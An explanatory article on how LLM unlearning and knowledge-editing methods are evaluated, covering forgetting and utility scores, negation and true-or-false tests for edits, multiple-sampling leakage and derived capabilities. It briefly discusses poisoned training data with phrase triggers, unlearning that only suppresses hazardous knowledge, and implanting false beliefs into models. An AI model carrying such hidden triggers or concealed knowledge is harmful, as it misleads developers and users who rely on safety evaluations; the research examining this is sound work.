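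Extraction strength depends heavily on wording. TOFU's answer about Carmen Montenegro's genre is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". If each word is one token, a model that produces the whole sentence without being given any of it scores 1. A model that still knows the genre but now phrases its answer differently might need to be given the first eight words, which gives 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. A model that never knew the genre could score 0.1 by adding "Fiction" after "Historical". A drop from 1 to 0.2 would look like substantial forgetting even though the model still knows the genre. On the retain set, the same change of wording would count as lost utility.

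Wang and colleagues report results for both the original answers and paraphrased ones. With the original wording, Llama-2-7B's extraction strength on the forget set after mixing was as follows (lower means more forgetting):

| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
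| Gradient ascent kept close to the original on the retain set | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Refusal training | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| RMU | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Before mixing, gradient ascent scored near zero on both the forget set and the retain set, so it forgot the data but left the model useless. After mixing, NPO beat gradient ascent with 10 and 20 authors but not with 2. Gradient difference, an older and simpler method, did best with 2 and 20 authors.

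The mixing equalizes utility only roughly. With 20 authors, the six methods kept between 85 and 95 percent of the original score on the retain set. Gradient ascent kept the least, which gave it a small advantage. The scores in the table are also for the mixed models, not the ones the methods produced. A developer could deploy a mixed model, but one who wants to use a method without mixing would learn little from its score here.

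$\tau$ sets how much loss is acceptable. At $\tau=0.95$, a method can lose up to 5 percent of the retain-set score without penalty, but if it loses more, the evaluator has to undo some of the forgetting. Only performance on the other invented authors counts towards this limit, so a mixed model could meet it and still have become worse at arithmetic.

### Correcting for chance and multiplying

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, propose a single score, S-Unlearning, that needs no mixing. For hazardous knowledge, they measure forgetting by accuracy on WMDP and utility by accuracy on MMLU. Guessing gives 0.25 on both. With $A_F$ for accuracy on WMDP and $A_R$ for accuracy on MMLU, the corrected values and the score are:

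$$\bar U=1-\frac{A_F-0.25}{0.75},\qquad \bar R=\frac{A_R-0.25}{0.75},\qquad S=\bar U\times\bar R$$

The corrected values range from 0 to 1. A model that guesses on every MMLU question scores zero, however much it has forgotten, whereas without the correction it would get credit for 25 percent utility.

Take a model that scores 0.55 on WMDP and 0.61 on MMLU before unlearning, and 0.31 and 0.58 afterwards:

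| Model | $\bar U$ | $\bar R$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| After unlearning | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The model scores 0.29 before unlearning because it already couldn't answer many WMDP questions. Its maximum score is 1 × 0.48 = 0.48, which it would get if it lost all its hazardous knowledge and none of its utility. Its result of 0.40 is therefore much better than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1.

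Atil and colleagues report scores between 0.27 and 0.30 for four untouched models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. RMU left the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B unchanged at 0.29 and 0.30, so a reader who saw only the scores after RMU might wrongly conclude that it had improved the models. Atil and colleagues' own method raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.28 to 0.43 but reduced Llama-3.1-8B's to 0.00, presumably because its accuracy on MMLU fell to about the level of guessing.

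Multiplication also sets a tradeoff between retention and forgetting. In the example, a model that forgot all the hazardous material would match the untouched model's score of 0.29 if $\bar R$ fell to 0.29, which corresponds to 47 percent on MMLU. Under this score, complete forgetting therefore offsets a 14-point loss of general knowledge. Under Wang and colleagues' approach, an evaluator with a strict $\tau$ would reject that model and mix the original weights back in. TOFU's model utility sets no tradeoff with forgetting, so its users have to decide when a drop is too large.

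### Questions that involve both sets

All these scores depend on the assumption that separate questions can test forgetting and utility. *Position* argues that this separation is artificial, because a real question can involve both what the model should forget and what it should keep. Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that it surveyed, 82 percent used separate forget and retain questions.

A trivial program can exploit the separation. *Position* describes a filter that returns a refusal whenever a TOFU question or answer contains the full name of an author in the forget set. Without changing the model, the filter refused at least 99.7 percent of the forget questions and left all the answers about other authors correct.

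The researchers paired each forget question with a retain question to break the separation, and measured ROUGE only on the retained answer. Refusal training did well when they asked the retain question alone but much worse when they paired it, mostly because the model refused the whole query. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget questions, also did much worse on the pairs. On the pair about Nikolai Abilov and Adwoa Ampomah, instead of refusing, ECO named both authors, including the one it should have forgotten. Gradient ascent scored about the same in both conditions, but its scores were lower to begin with.

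They also changed MMLU by replacing one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's forget data. They removed questions with "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been correct. The change should make the questions easier, if anything, and the original Zephyr-7B generally did improve. But after RMU, accuracy dropped by about 28 points, to near chance. RMU-LAT, which adds adversarial training to RMU, did even worse.

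The comparison with the original model is strong evidence that RMU caused the failure, but it doesn't show that all methods fail this way. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, replaced wrong options with various terms from the forget data. RMU's score fell from 61 to 50 percent, while the scores for gradient ascent and NPO hardly changed.

Hu and colleagues also paired questions on four benchmarks. In the Harry Potter test, ROUGE on the retained answers fell from 0.31 to 0.14 after gradient ascent. This drop is harder to interpret than the one on MMLU because they give no such score for the original model, and that model may also answer differently when it gets two questions at once. The order of the questions doesn't seem to matter much, since *SEPS* (2025) found that a forget question interfered with the retained answer whether it came before or after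 the retain question.

Work from October 2026 includes the missing comparison. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, define forget-adjacent utility as accuracy on harmless questions that follow or contain material related to the forget set. They placed a WMDP question in front of each MMLU question and marked only the MMLU answer. The results for Zephyr-7B were:

| Model | MMLU question alone | After a WMDP question |
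|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1% | 55.9% |
| RMU | 56.5% | 29.5% |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5% | 24.5% |
| RA² | 56.6% | 42.2% |

The original model loses 2 points, and the model edited with RMU loses 27. In one example, the edited model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but when the same question followed a preface about biosecurity, it wrote "This is a saaaa".

Ling and colleagues attribute the failure to where unlearning moves the model's internal representations. RMU pushes the representations of forget-set text towards a random vector, and later layers may not be able to use the result. Their method, RA², instead pulls these representations towards those of nearby text from the retain set. When they reversed this pull, MMLU stayed at about 57 percent, but accuracy after a WMDP question fell from 43 to 24 percent. RA² still scores 14 points below the original model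 on the combined questions.

A combined score such as S-Unlearning would not show this difference. On the WMDP biology results, it is about 0.40 for RMU, 0.40 for RMU-LAT and 0.39 for RA². These scores are practically equal, although the model trained with one of the methods answers far more harmless questions correctly after a hazardous one.

### Who decides what counts as utility

Some knowledge does not clearly belong to either set. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that has unlearned bioweapons and is then asked whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is an ordinary medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also be used as a weapon. A hospital would count a correct answer as utility, while a developer mainly concerned about misuse might accept a refusal.

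The people who build a benchmark decide what a model should keep when they choose the questions. WMDP counts virology as knowledge to keep, so RMU's drop to 26 percent is a failure by the benchmark's own standard. RWKU requires a model to forget a famous person and still answer questions about closely related subjects. In *BLUR*, Hu and colleagues left such questions out of the retain set, because forgetting the person could reasonably affect them too, and had GPT-4o suggest unrelated subjects instead. A model could therefore lose points on RWKU for forgetting something that *BLUR* doesn't test.

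When the aim is to remove the influence of particular data, a model retrained without that data can help determine what the unlearned model should retain. If the retrained model can't answer a retain question, the unlearned model shouldn't have to. In MUSE's Harry Potter test, the original model scored 66.9 on retained knowledge and the retrained model scored 69.1, so removing the books needn't reduce utility there. The seven unlearning methods that Ling and colleagues compared scored between 37 and 65.

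For hazardous knowledge, no such reference usually exists, so the developer has to decide what to protect. It is safest to decide before unlearning, because a developer who has seen the results can choose whichever tests the model passed. *PreUnlearn* (2026) proposes checking in advance which other knowledge a forget set is likely to damage. The developer can then set a minimum score for each layer, including harmless questions that mention the forgotten subject, and report disputed areas such as virology separately.

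## Does a successful edit change what the model knows?

An edited model that answers "University of Michigan" when asked which university Watts Humphrey attended may have learned a new fact about him, or only to associate that phrase with his name. Efficacy is the same in both cases, but other questions can distinguish them. A model that learned only the association might also answer "University of Michigan" when asked which university Humphrey did not attend, or reply "false" to the statement that he attended the University of Michigan.

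Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspect that many edits only make the model produce a chosen phrase. They compare editing to adversarial attacks, in which a little meaningless noise makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. An editing method also searches for a small change that produces a chosen output, and its objective doesn't require the change to involve the meaning of the fact.

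The way locate-then-edit methods work adds to the suspicion. MEMIT changes what the model retrieves at the last token of the subject's name. A language model processes text from left to right, so in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not", it processes "Darrieux" before "not". The edit therefore has the same effect there whether or not the sentence is negated, and only later computation can take account of "not".

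### Editing and asking with "not"

Liu and colleagues tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took 2,000 edits from each of four datasets (CounterFact, ZsRE, MQuAKE and WikiCounterfact) and made them in batches of 100. They wrote a positive and a negated version of each edit and each question, and counted how often the model gave the target answer. For MEMIT with Llama-3 on CounterFact, the results were:

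| Edit | Question | Is "English" a correct answer? | How often the model gives the target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrieux's mother tongue is English | Her mother tongue is … | Yes | 98.2% |
| Darrieux's mother tongue is English | Her mother tongue is not … | No | 69.4% |
| Darrieux's mother tongue is not English | Her mother tongue is not … | Yes | 97.8% |
| Darrieux's mother tongue is not English | Her mother tongue is … | No | 81.5% |

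The first row measures ordinary efficacy. The second shows that the model usually gives the same word when the question contains "not". In the last row, an edit meant to rule out English makes the model give English as Darrieux's mother tongue.

Liu and colleagues combine the four numbers into rectified efficacy. They subtract each score for a wrong use of the target answer from each score for a correct use, which gives four differences, and then take the average. This is the same as:

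$$\text{Rectified efficacy}=\frac{S_{++}+S_{--}}{2}-\frac{S_{+-}+S_{-+}}{2}$$

The first sign shows whether the edit is positive or negated, and the second shows whether the question is. For MEMIT, the score is (98.2 + 97.8)/2 − (69.4 + 81.5)/2, or about 22.6. A model that gave the target answer only where it was correct would score 100, and one that ignored "not" would score 0.

A model that never gave the target answer would also score 0, so rectified efficacy is hard to interpret without ordinary efficacy. The third row also has more than one correct answer. After an edit that rules out English, a model could correctly complete "is not" with "German" and still lose points.

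MEMIT's rectified efficacy with Llama-3 was 9.9 on ZsRE, 26.7 on MQuAKE and 50.7 on WikiCounterfact. The WikiCounterfact results contradict Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets. On WikiCounterfact, MEMIT gave the target answer to 77.5 percent of the ordinary questions and only 6.2 percent of the negated ones, and no other method exceeded 8.2 percent on the negated ones. The same methods made the edits in all four datasets, so the editing procedure alone can't explain the failures on the other three.

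### Judging the new fact true or false

In another test, the edited model reads the statement "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" and has to reply "True" or "False". The target answer is now part of the question, so the model can't pass by producing it. The results on CounterFact included:

| Model | Method | Gives the target answer | Judges the statement true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 93.4% | 37.3% |
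| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 86.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 98.2% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 76.5% |

After MEMIT's edits, Qwen usually completes the sentence about Darrieux's mother tongue with "English", but usually rejects the same claim when asked to judge it. With AlphaEdit on Llama-3, the gap between the two tests is only 19 points, so how serious the problem looks depends heavily on the model.

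The expected reply is always "True", so a model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score. This may have happened with EMMET, a method related to MEMIT. On MQuAKE, Qwen edited with EMMET gave the target answer only 38 percent of the time but judged 74 percent of the statements true. An evaluator can check for this by also testing the old statement, that Darrieux's mother tongue is French, and some unrelated false statements, all of which the edited model should reject.

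Liu and colleagues did use the model's replies from before the edit. They left out statements that the model judged true both before and after the edit, but kept those it judged true before and false after. Suppose the unedited model rejects 80 of 100 statements and accepts 20. After the edits, it accepts 40 of the 80 and rejects 5 of the 20. Their rule counts the 80 and the 5, so the score is 40/85, or 47 percent. Counting only the 80 that the model originally rejected gives 40/80, or 50 percent. The rule can therefore make an editing method look somewhat worse than it is.

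They also don't report how often the unedited models accept true statements of facts those models already know. If the unedited Qwen also rejected many of these statements, editing would not explain all of its 56-point gap.

### Unedited models also struggle with "not"

The negation test needs a similar baseline. Before the edit, an evaluator would ask Llama-3 to complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" and count how often it gave the true answer, in this case "French". If it did so for about 69 percent of the prompts, edited facts would be no different from ordinary ones on this test. Liu and colleagues give no results for unedited models on negated questions.

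Later work on other datasets suggests that the baseline would be high. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and added "not" or a similar word. When asked what is not the capital of Spain, for example, a model might still answer "Madrid". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct repeated its original answer in 71 percent of cases on average, and in 86 percent of those built from RippleEdits facts. Larger commercial models did better, but GPT-5.6 Luna still repeated its answer in 52 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 percent.

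MEMIT's 69.4 percent is in the same range. The comparison is indirect because the facts, the wording of the questions and the version of Llama all differ, but it greatly weakens the claim that a wrong answer to a negated question shows that an edit is fake. Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. Edits tend to give the target answer a very high probability, so we would expect frequent repetition even if the model had really learned the new fact.

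Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, help explain the failures. They tested six unedited models with pairs of prompts that differed only in a word such as "not". Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer 95.2 percent of the time without the negation and 50.5 percent of the time with it. One model's error was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet in 97.4 percent of the pairs, the negation moved Llama's preference in the right direction, though often not far enough to change the answer. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose to 67.8 percent when they restricted some attention modules in the later layers, so the model had evidently processed the "not" before later computation overrode it.

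This suggests a better negation test, in which the evaluator compares how much adding "not" to the prompt lowers the probability of the target answer for edited facts and for facts the model learned in training. A much smaller drop for edited facts would support the claim that edits make the model produce the target answer regardless of what the sentence means.

The results of the negated edits are harder to blame on the model's poor handling of "not", because the question in the last row of the table doesn't contain that word. The same weakness may still be the cause. For that edit, MEMIT searches for a value that makes the model write "English" after "is not". If the later layers mostly ignore "not", the same value will also make the model write "English" after "is". Even so, the edit makes the model produce the word "English" when the developer wanted it to deny that the answer is English.

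### Choosing between the old and the new answer

Gu and colleagues avoid negation by showing the model the old and new answers side by side. In one of their examples, the question is who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene. Llama-3-8B-Instruct originally answered "Aubert", and the edit changes this to "John Russell Hind". The edited model can choose "Aubert", "John Russell Hind" or "I am uncertain". Another version of the test leaves out "I am uncertain".

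The test uses 1,000 questions from ZsRE. For each, the unedited model wrote short passages supporting its own answer, then read them and answered again. Gu and colleagues kept only the questions whose answer stayed the same, so the edits had to replace answers the model gave consistently.

If a model gives the new answer in free generation but doesn't choose it from the options, they call this surface compliance. They also placed passages before some of the questions to see whether the edit would hold up. The results after one round of editing, in percent, were:

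| Model | New answer in free generation | New answer chosen, no passage | After a passage supporting the old answer | After a passage supporting the new answer | After a passage supporting a third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 |

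After editing with UltraEdit, the model writes the new answer three times as often as before, but chooses it only 3.6 percentage points more often. With 1,000 questions, an increase that small could be due to chance. Teacher forcing can't explain why the two results differ, because the model generated its answers freely.

The two scores also set a minimum for surface compliance. If the model writes the new answer to 58.5 percent of the questions and chooses it for 37.3 percent, it must write the new answer without choosing it for at least 21 percent. For RLEdit, the minimum is 31 percent. AlphaEdit's two scores are almost equal, so its minimum is zero, although the model could still write the new answer to some questions and choose it on different ones.

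An edit can change probabilities a lot and still produce only surface compliance. After RLEdit's edits, the log-probability margin of the new answer over the old one averaged 8.17, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 3,500 to 1, but the model still chose the new answer less than half the time.

### Passages that support or contradict the edit

When a passage supports the new answer, all four models, including the unedited one, choose it about 90 percent of the time. When a passage supports the old answer, AlphaEdit's score falls from 79.4 to 5.9 percent, below the unedited model's 14.0. Gu and colleagues conclude that editing mainly weakens the original answer rather than precisely overwriting it.

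Here they ran the most important control by giving the unedited model the same kinds of passages. Its results also weaken the case against AlphaEdit. When a passage supported the new answer, the unedited model kept its old one at most 11.5 percent of the time, even though the questions were chosen because the model had answered them consistently. A contrary passage therefore changes an ordinary answer nearly as easily as an edited one. The prompt also includes an instruction to use the given information as well as the model's own knowledge, so a model that follows the passage is following instructions.

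The passage supporting a third answer is more informative because it favours neither the old answer nor the new one. With this passage, the model edited with AlphaEdit still chose the new answer 53.6 percent of the time, compared with 31.5 percent for the unedited model. The model edited with UltraEdit was again close to the unedited one.

### Editing the same fact again

Some facts change more than once, so Gu and colleagues edited each of the 1,000 facts three times. The first round inserted the new answer, the second replaced it with a false one, and the third restored the answer from the first round. In the asteroid example, the discoverer becomes Hind, then Karl Ludwig Harding, then Hind again. The share of questions on which the model chose the current target answer was:

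| Method | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

The model edited with AlphaEdit chose the restored answers, such as Hind, 23 points less often after the third round than after the first. Gu and colleagues attribute this drop to lasting traces of the conflicting edits.

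Damage from the sheer number of edits is another possible explanation. By the end of the third round, the model has received 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit's scores on general benchmarks fall as edits accumulate. The three-round experiment has no comparison that separates this damage from the effect of the reversals. An evaluator could add one by making the first 1,000 edits, then 1,000 edits to other facts, and then the first 1,000 again. If the final score were still close to 79 percent, the reversals would be the cause.

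The second round also lacks a baseline. The unedited model chose the first-round answers 33.7 percent of the time, perhaps because they were correct and it partly recognized them. The second-round answers were false, so the unedited model might have chosen them much less often. A score of 8 percent could therefore be an improvement, no change or a decline.

### Multiple choice is also behaviour

Gu and colleagues present the multiple-choice test as a way to examine the model's internal beliefs. But a chosen letter is also an output, and it isn't obvious that it reveals more about the model's knowledge than a written answer does. When the two answers disagree, the model may have learned to write the new answer without learning the fact, or it may know the fact but handle the multiple-choice format badly.

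The format strongly affected the unedited model's answers. It abandoned its own consistent answers for the new ones on a third of the questions, so ordinary answers often fail the test too. Adding an irrelevant passage reduced its choice of the new answer from 33.7 to 17.6 percent. In a separate check with several versions of the prompt, it chose the new answer between 38 and 51 percent of the time on average. The order of the options made little difference, but including "uncertain" as an option raised the share by about 10 percentage points. Gu and colleagues report this check only for the unedited model. Running it on the edited models would show whether the low scores for RLEdit and UltraEdit persist when the prompt changes.

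AlphaEdit's 79.4 percent is evidence against the general charge, because it shows that an edit can affect a model's choices as well as its wording. However, AlphaEdit changed the probabilities of answers to unrelated questions more than RLEdit or UltraEdit did, and it did badly on the true-or-false test with Qwen. All of these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the multiple-choice test uses a single dataset.

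### Signs that the old answer is still there

A model can learn a new fact and still hold the old one. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed text about the old answer before the question and examined the edited models' internal activity. They showed that attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) in the later layers help cause the model to return to the old answer. Edits to earlier layers can leave this route to the old answer intact.

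It is less clear how often this matters. When the question was preceded by a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, Llama-3-8B reverted to the old answer in 72.5 percent of cases after AlphaEdit and 52.8 percent after MEMIT. But Xie and colleagues had kept only cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already reverted, so these percentages don't apply to edits in general.

Edited models can also contradict themselves without any such text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, counted replies that stated the new fact and then denied it. They used direct questions as well as prompts that mentioned both answers and asked for more detail. The combined rate was close to 30 percent for AlphaEdit and reached 47.3 percent for AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning.

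As a control, they also made unedited models start their replies with the new fact and then continue freely. Qwen2.5-7B went on to contradict the fact in 95.6 percent of cases. When the prompt included a story explaining the change, such as an agreement to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the rate fell to 6.6 percent.

Li and colleagues conclude that inserting isolated facts is inherently flawed, but the control also supports a more favourable view of the edits. An unedited model that was made to start its reply with the new fact, with no other change, contradicted itself more often than any of the edited models. The edits must therefore have changed more than the opening of the reply, although the edited models still contradicted themselves.

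### What would count as changed knowledge

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proposes three criteria for whether a model believes an inserted fact. The model should use the fact in related tasks, keep to it under scrutiny, and represent it internally as it represents true statements. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven, and defend that temperature when someone argues against it.

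Slocum and colleagues applied these criteria to 24 false facts, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the models in most editing research. AlphaEdit did poorly on related tasks and under pressure. This was a harder job than the usual single edit, because they had to break a detailed description of each false fact into many one-sentence edits. Fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true worked much better, except for claims that clearly contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

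The experiments also included models that received the false fact only in a prompt. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so these models' results show which tests a temporary change can pass. They did well on related tasks, and a standard probe (a simple classifier that separates true from false statements by their internal representations) usually classified the inserted facts as true. They did much worse when another model argued against the fact, while the models trained on documents usually kept to it. Success on related tasks or on one kind of probe therefore does not establish a lasting change in what the model knows.

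No single test can show whether an edit has changed what a model knows, and it would be unfair to require perfect scores, because models also fail many of these tests on facts they learned in training. A fairer standard is to compare the edited fact with ordinary facts that the same model states with similar confidence. For the Humphrey edit, these could be the universities of other computer scientists. The edit has changed the model's knowledge to the extent that the model does as well on Humphrey as on them when it completes a negated sentence, judges a statement, chooses between answers, names the university's city or responds to a misleading passage. A separate test should check that the model is no more likely to revert to Trinity College, the old answer, than to name any other university that Humphrey could plausibly have attended.

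## Does a high forgetting score mean the knowledge is gone?

If an unlearned model fails every question about Nikolai Abilov, the invented author from Astana, the information may be gone from the model (removal), or the model may still contain it but no longer output it (suppression). Most forgetting scores are based on the model's answers, which can look the same in both cases.

### What else the data taught the model

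*Position*, the 2026 paper on the scope of the term "machine unlearning", starts from the fact that the usual forgetting scores improve whenever the model fails to produce the known answer, so methods that teach it to refuse or evade score well. Researchers who select methods by these scores will get better at blocking answers, whether or not the data still influences the model.

The scores also miss anything the model learned from the data beyond the answers. *Position* calls an ability a "derived capability" if it comes from the forget set and also works on other material. In its main example, a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning generated by another company's model. The developer's model gets better at mathematics, and the developer later has to make it unlearn the data.

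Suppose the model solves 70 percent of new problems and would have solved 50 percent without the unauthorized data (the figures are invented). After unlearning, it refuses every problem in the forget set, which gives it a perfect forgetting score. To find out whether the developer still benefits from the data, an evaluator has to use new problems:

$$\text{Remaining gain}=\frac{A_U-A_R}{A_0-A_R}$$

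$A_0$, $A_U$ and $A_R$ are the accuracies of the original model, the unlearned model and the retrained reference. If the unlearned model still solves 70 percent, the whole gain remains, and if it solves 55 percent, a quarter of the gain remains. The right result is 50 percent rather than zero because the model learned much of its mathematics from data the developer was allowed to use.

The derived behaviour is easier to measure when the data is poisoned. An attacker plants training examples that make the model misbehave, for instance whenever a certain phrase appears. The evaluator then checks whether the phrase still triggers the misbehaviour, since it doesn't matter whether the model can recite the examples. *Position* cites experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such effects.

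This argument needs the retrained reference $A_R$, because without it nobody can say how much of the 70 percent came from the unauthorized data. Where retraining is infeasible, *Position* suggests openly stating a substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or the last version of the model saved before it saw the data. A smaller model may have gained more or less from the same data, so a smaller study gives only a rough estimate.

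### The same fact in other words

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, found that low scores can accompany an answer that still contains the fact. They applied NPO to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that had learned TOFU's invented authors. One question asks in which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes. The original reply was a full sentence saying that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English." The scores were:

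| Measure (lower means more forgetting) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original answer | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 minus the truth ratio | 0.63 | 0.34 |

ROUGE fell because the new reply shares only "writes", "in" and "English" with the original sentence, but "English" is the answer.

Li and colleagues attribute the rewording to what they call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1, so if unlearning makes one reply less likely, others must become more likely. Suppose the original sentence has a probability of 0.80, a shorter sentence with the same fact has 0.10, and all replies without the fact together have 0.10. If unlearning pushes the original down to 0.05 and the rest grow in proportion, the shorter sentence rises to 0.475. The probability of the original sentence has then fallen by 94 percent, but the probability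 that the model states the fact has fallen by only 42 percent, from 0.90 to 0.525.

The example about English shows that the scores can miss a correct answer. It is weaker evidence that the model remembers Hsiao, because a model that had never seen her profile might also guess English. An unusual detail would be more convincing. For example, another unlearned model still said that an author's parents were a florist and a game developer. To catch reworded answers, Li and colleagues had a language model rate each reply from 0 to 5, both for how natural it was and for how far it departed from the original answer.

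### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks record a single reply to each question, made by always choosing the most probable token. Chatbots usually choose partly at random, so someone who repeats a question may get a different answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measure the worst of $k$ replies:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\right]$$

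$S_j$ is the score of the $j$-th reply, from 0 (reveals nothing) to 1 (reveals the answer). If every reply scores either 0 or 1, leak@$k$ is the probability that at least one of $k$ replies reveals the answer. To estimate it, Reisizadeh and colleagues generate $n=200$ replies to a question, count the number $c$ that reveal the answer, and calculate:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ replies picked from the 200 include none of the revealing ones. If 4 of the 200 replies reveal the answer, leak@1 is 2 percent, leak@10 is 19 percent and leak@128 is 98 percent.

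On TOFU, they used a separate model to judge whether each reply implied the correct answer. The results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which drew its tokens from the full range of possibilities, included:

| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained reference | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
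| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. However, the retrained reference also rises from 17 to 62 percent, although it was never trained on the forgotten authors. With enough attempts, a model can get many answers right by chance. In another example, a news article reported that a Polish bus route to Hel had been renumbered from 666 to 669. A model trained without the article still gave the new number in one of 64 replies.

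The gap between an unlearned model and the reference is therefore more informative than the rise. For NPO, the gap grows from about 4 points with one reply to 12 points with 128. This is evidence that NPO leaves some knowledge behind, though far less than the 74.5 percent suggests, and that testing with a single reply understates how much remains.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, repeatedly samples the model's replies during unlearning and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. Its 4.1 percent is an excellent result for a developer who wants to keep the answers from users, but the unlearned model imitates the retrained model poorly because it avoids answers that an uninformed model would often guess.

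The sampling settings also matter. When the model could choose only among the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 20 percent, sampling more replies hardly raised the leakage, because so few tokens qualify that the model nearly always gives the same reply. Evaluators should use and report the settings the developer will use.

### Sentences and facts beyond the forget set

Someone who asks a developer to remove a novel from a model may also expect the model to lose what it learned about the novel's characters and plot. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether forgetting scores cover this related material. They trained Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used the unlearning method NPO to make it forget one novel. In the fan fiction based on that novel, sentences less similar to the novel tended to look less forgotten.

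The score in that experiment came from a membership inference attack, which is meant to detect training data. The model had also trained on the fan fiction, which was not in the forget set, so a high score on it could be correct.

Jia and colleagues' main experiment avoids this problem by generating new sentences. They trained the original model further on the forget set and looked for sentences that this made more probable, which suggests that the sentences are connected to the forgotten text. A program also rewrote the sentences to make their internal representations less similar to those of the forget set. They kept 100 fluent sentences for each combination of model and forget set.

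They then compared scores on the derived sentences with scores on the forget set:

$$d=\frac{\bar m_{\text{derived}}-\bar m_{\text{forget}}}{s}$$

The two means are average scores, with higher values meaning less forgetting, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. If the means are 0.6 and 0.4 and $s$ is 0.25, $d$ is 0.8. They called a metric inconsistent when $d$ was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

The study covered seven metrics, including the likelihood of a sentence, three membership inference attacks and a measure that reads the model's intermediate layers. It used Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, two unlearning methods (NPO and RMU) and three forget sets, which makes 126 comparisons. The metrics were inconsistent in 77 of them, or 61 percent:

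| Forget set | Inconsistent comparisons | Derived sentences looked less forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 of 42 | 38 |
| Toxic comments | 17 of 42 | 15 |
| Hazardous biology | 22 of 42 | 15 |

In nine of the 77, the derived sentences looked more forgotten than the forget set. The pattern is strong for the novel and much weaker for the other two sets. It is also partly due to how the sentences were selected. When Jia and colleagues dropped the requirement that the derived sentences be unusually far from the forget set, the differences shrank, and some nearly disappeared.

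It is also unclear whether the metrics are at fault. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the unlearning methods may have suppressed the exact sentences but not the related ones, in which case the metrics measured both correctly. They reply that a metric for copyright or safety should report the worst result over all related material. This is a good reason to test more than the forget set, but it doesn't show that the seven formulas are wrong. They also didn't compare the scores with those of a retrained model, which might also assign fairly high probability to some of the derived sentences.

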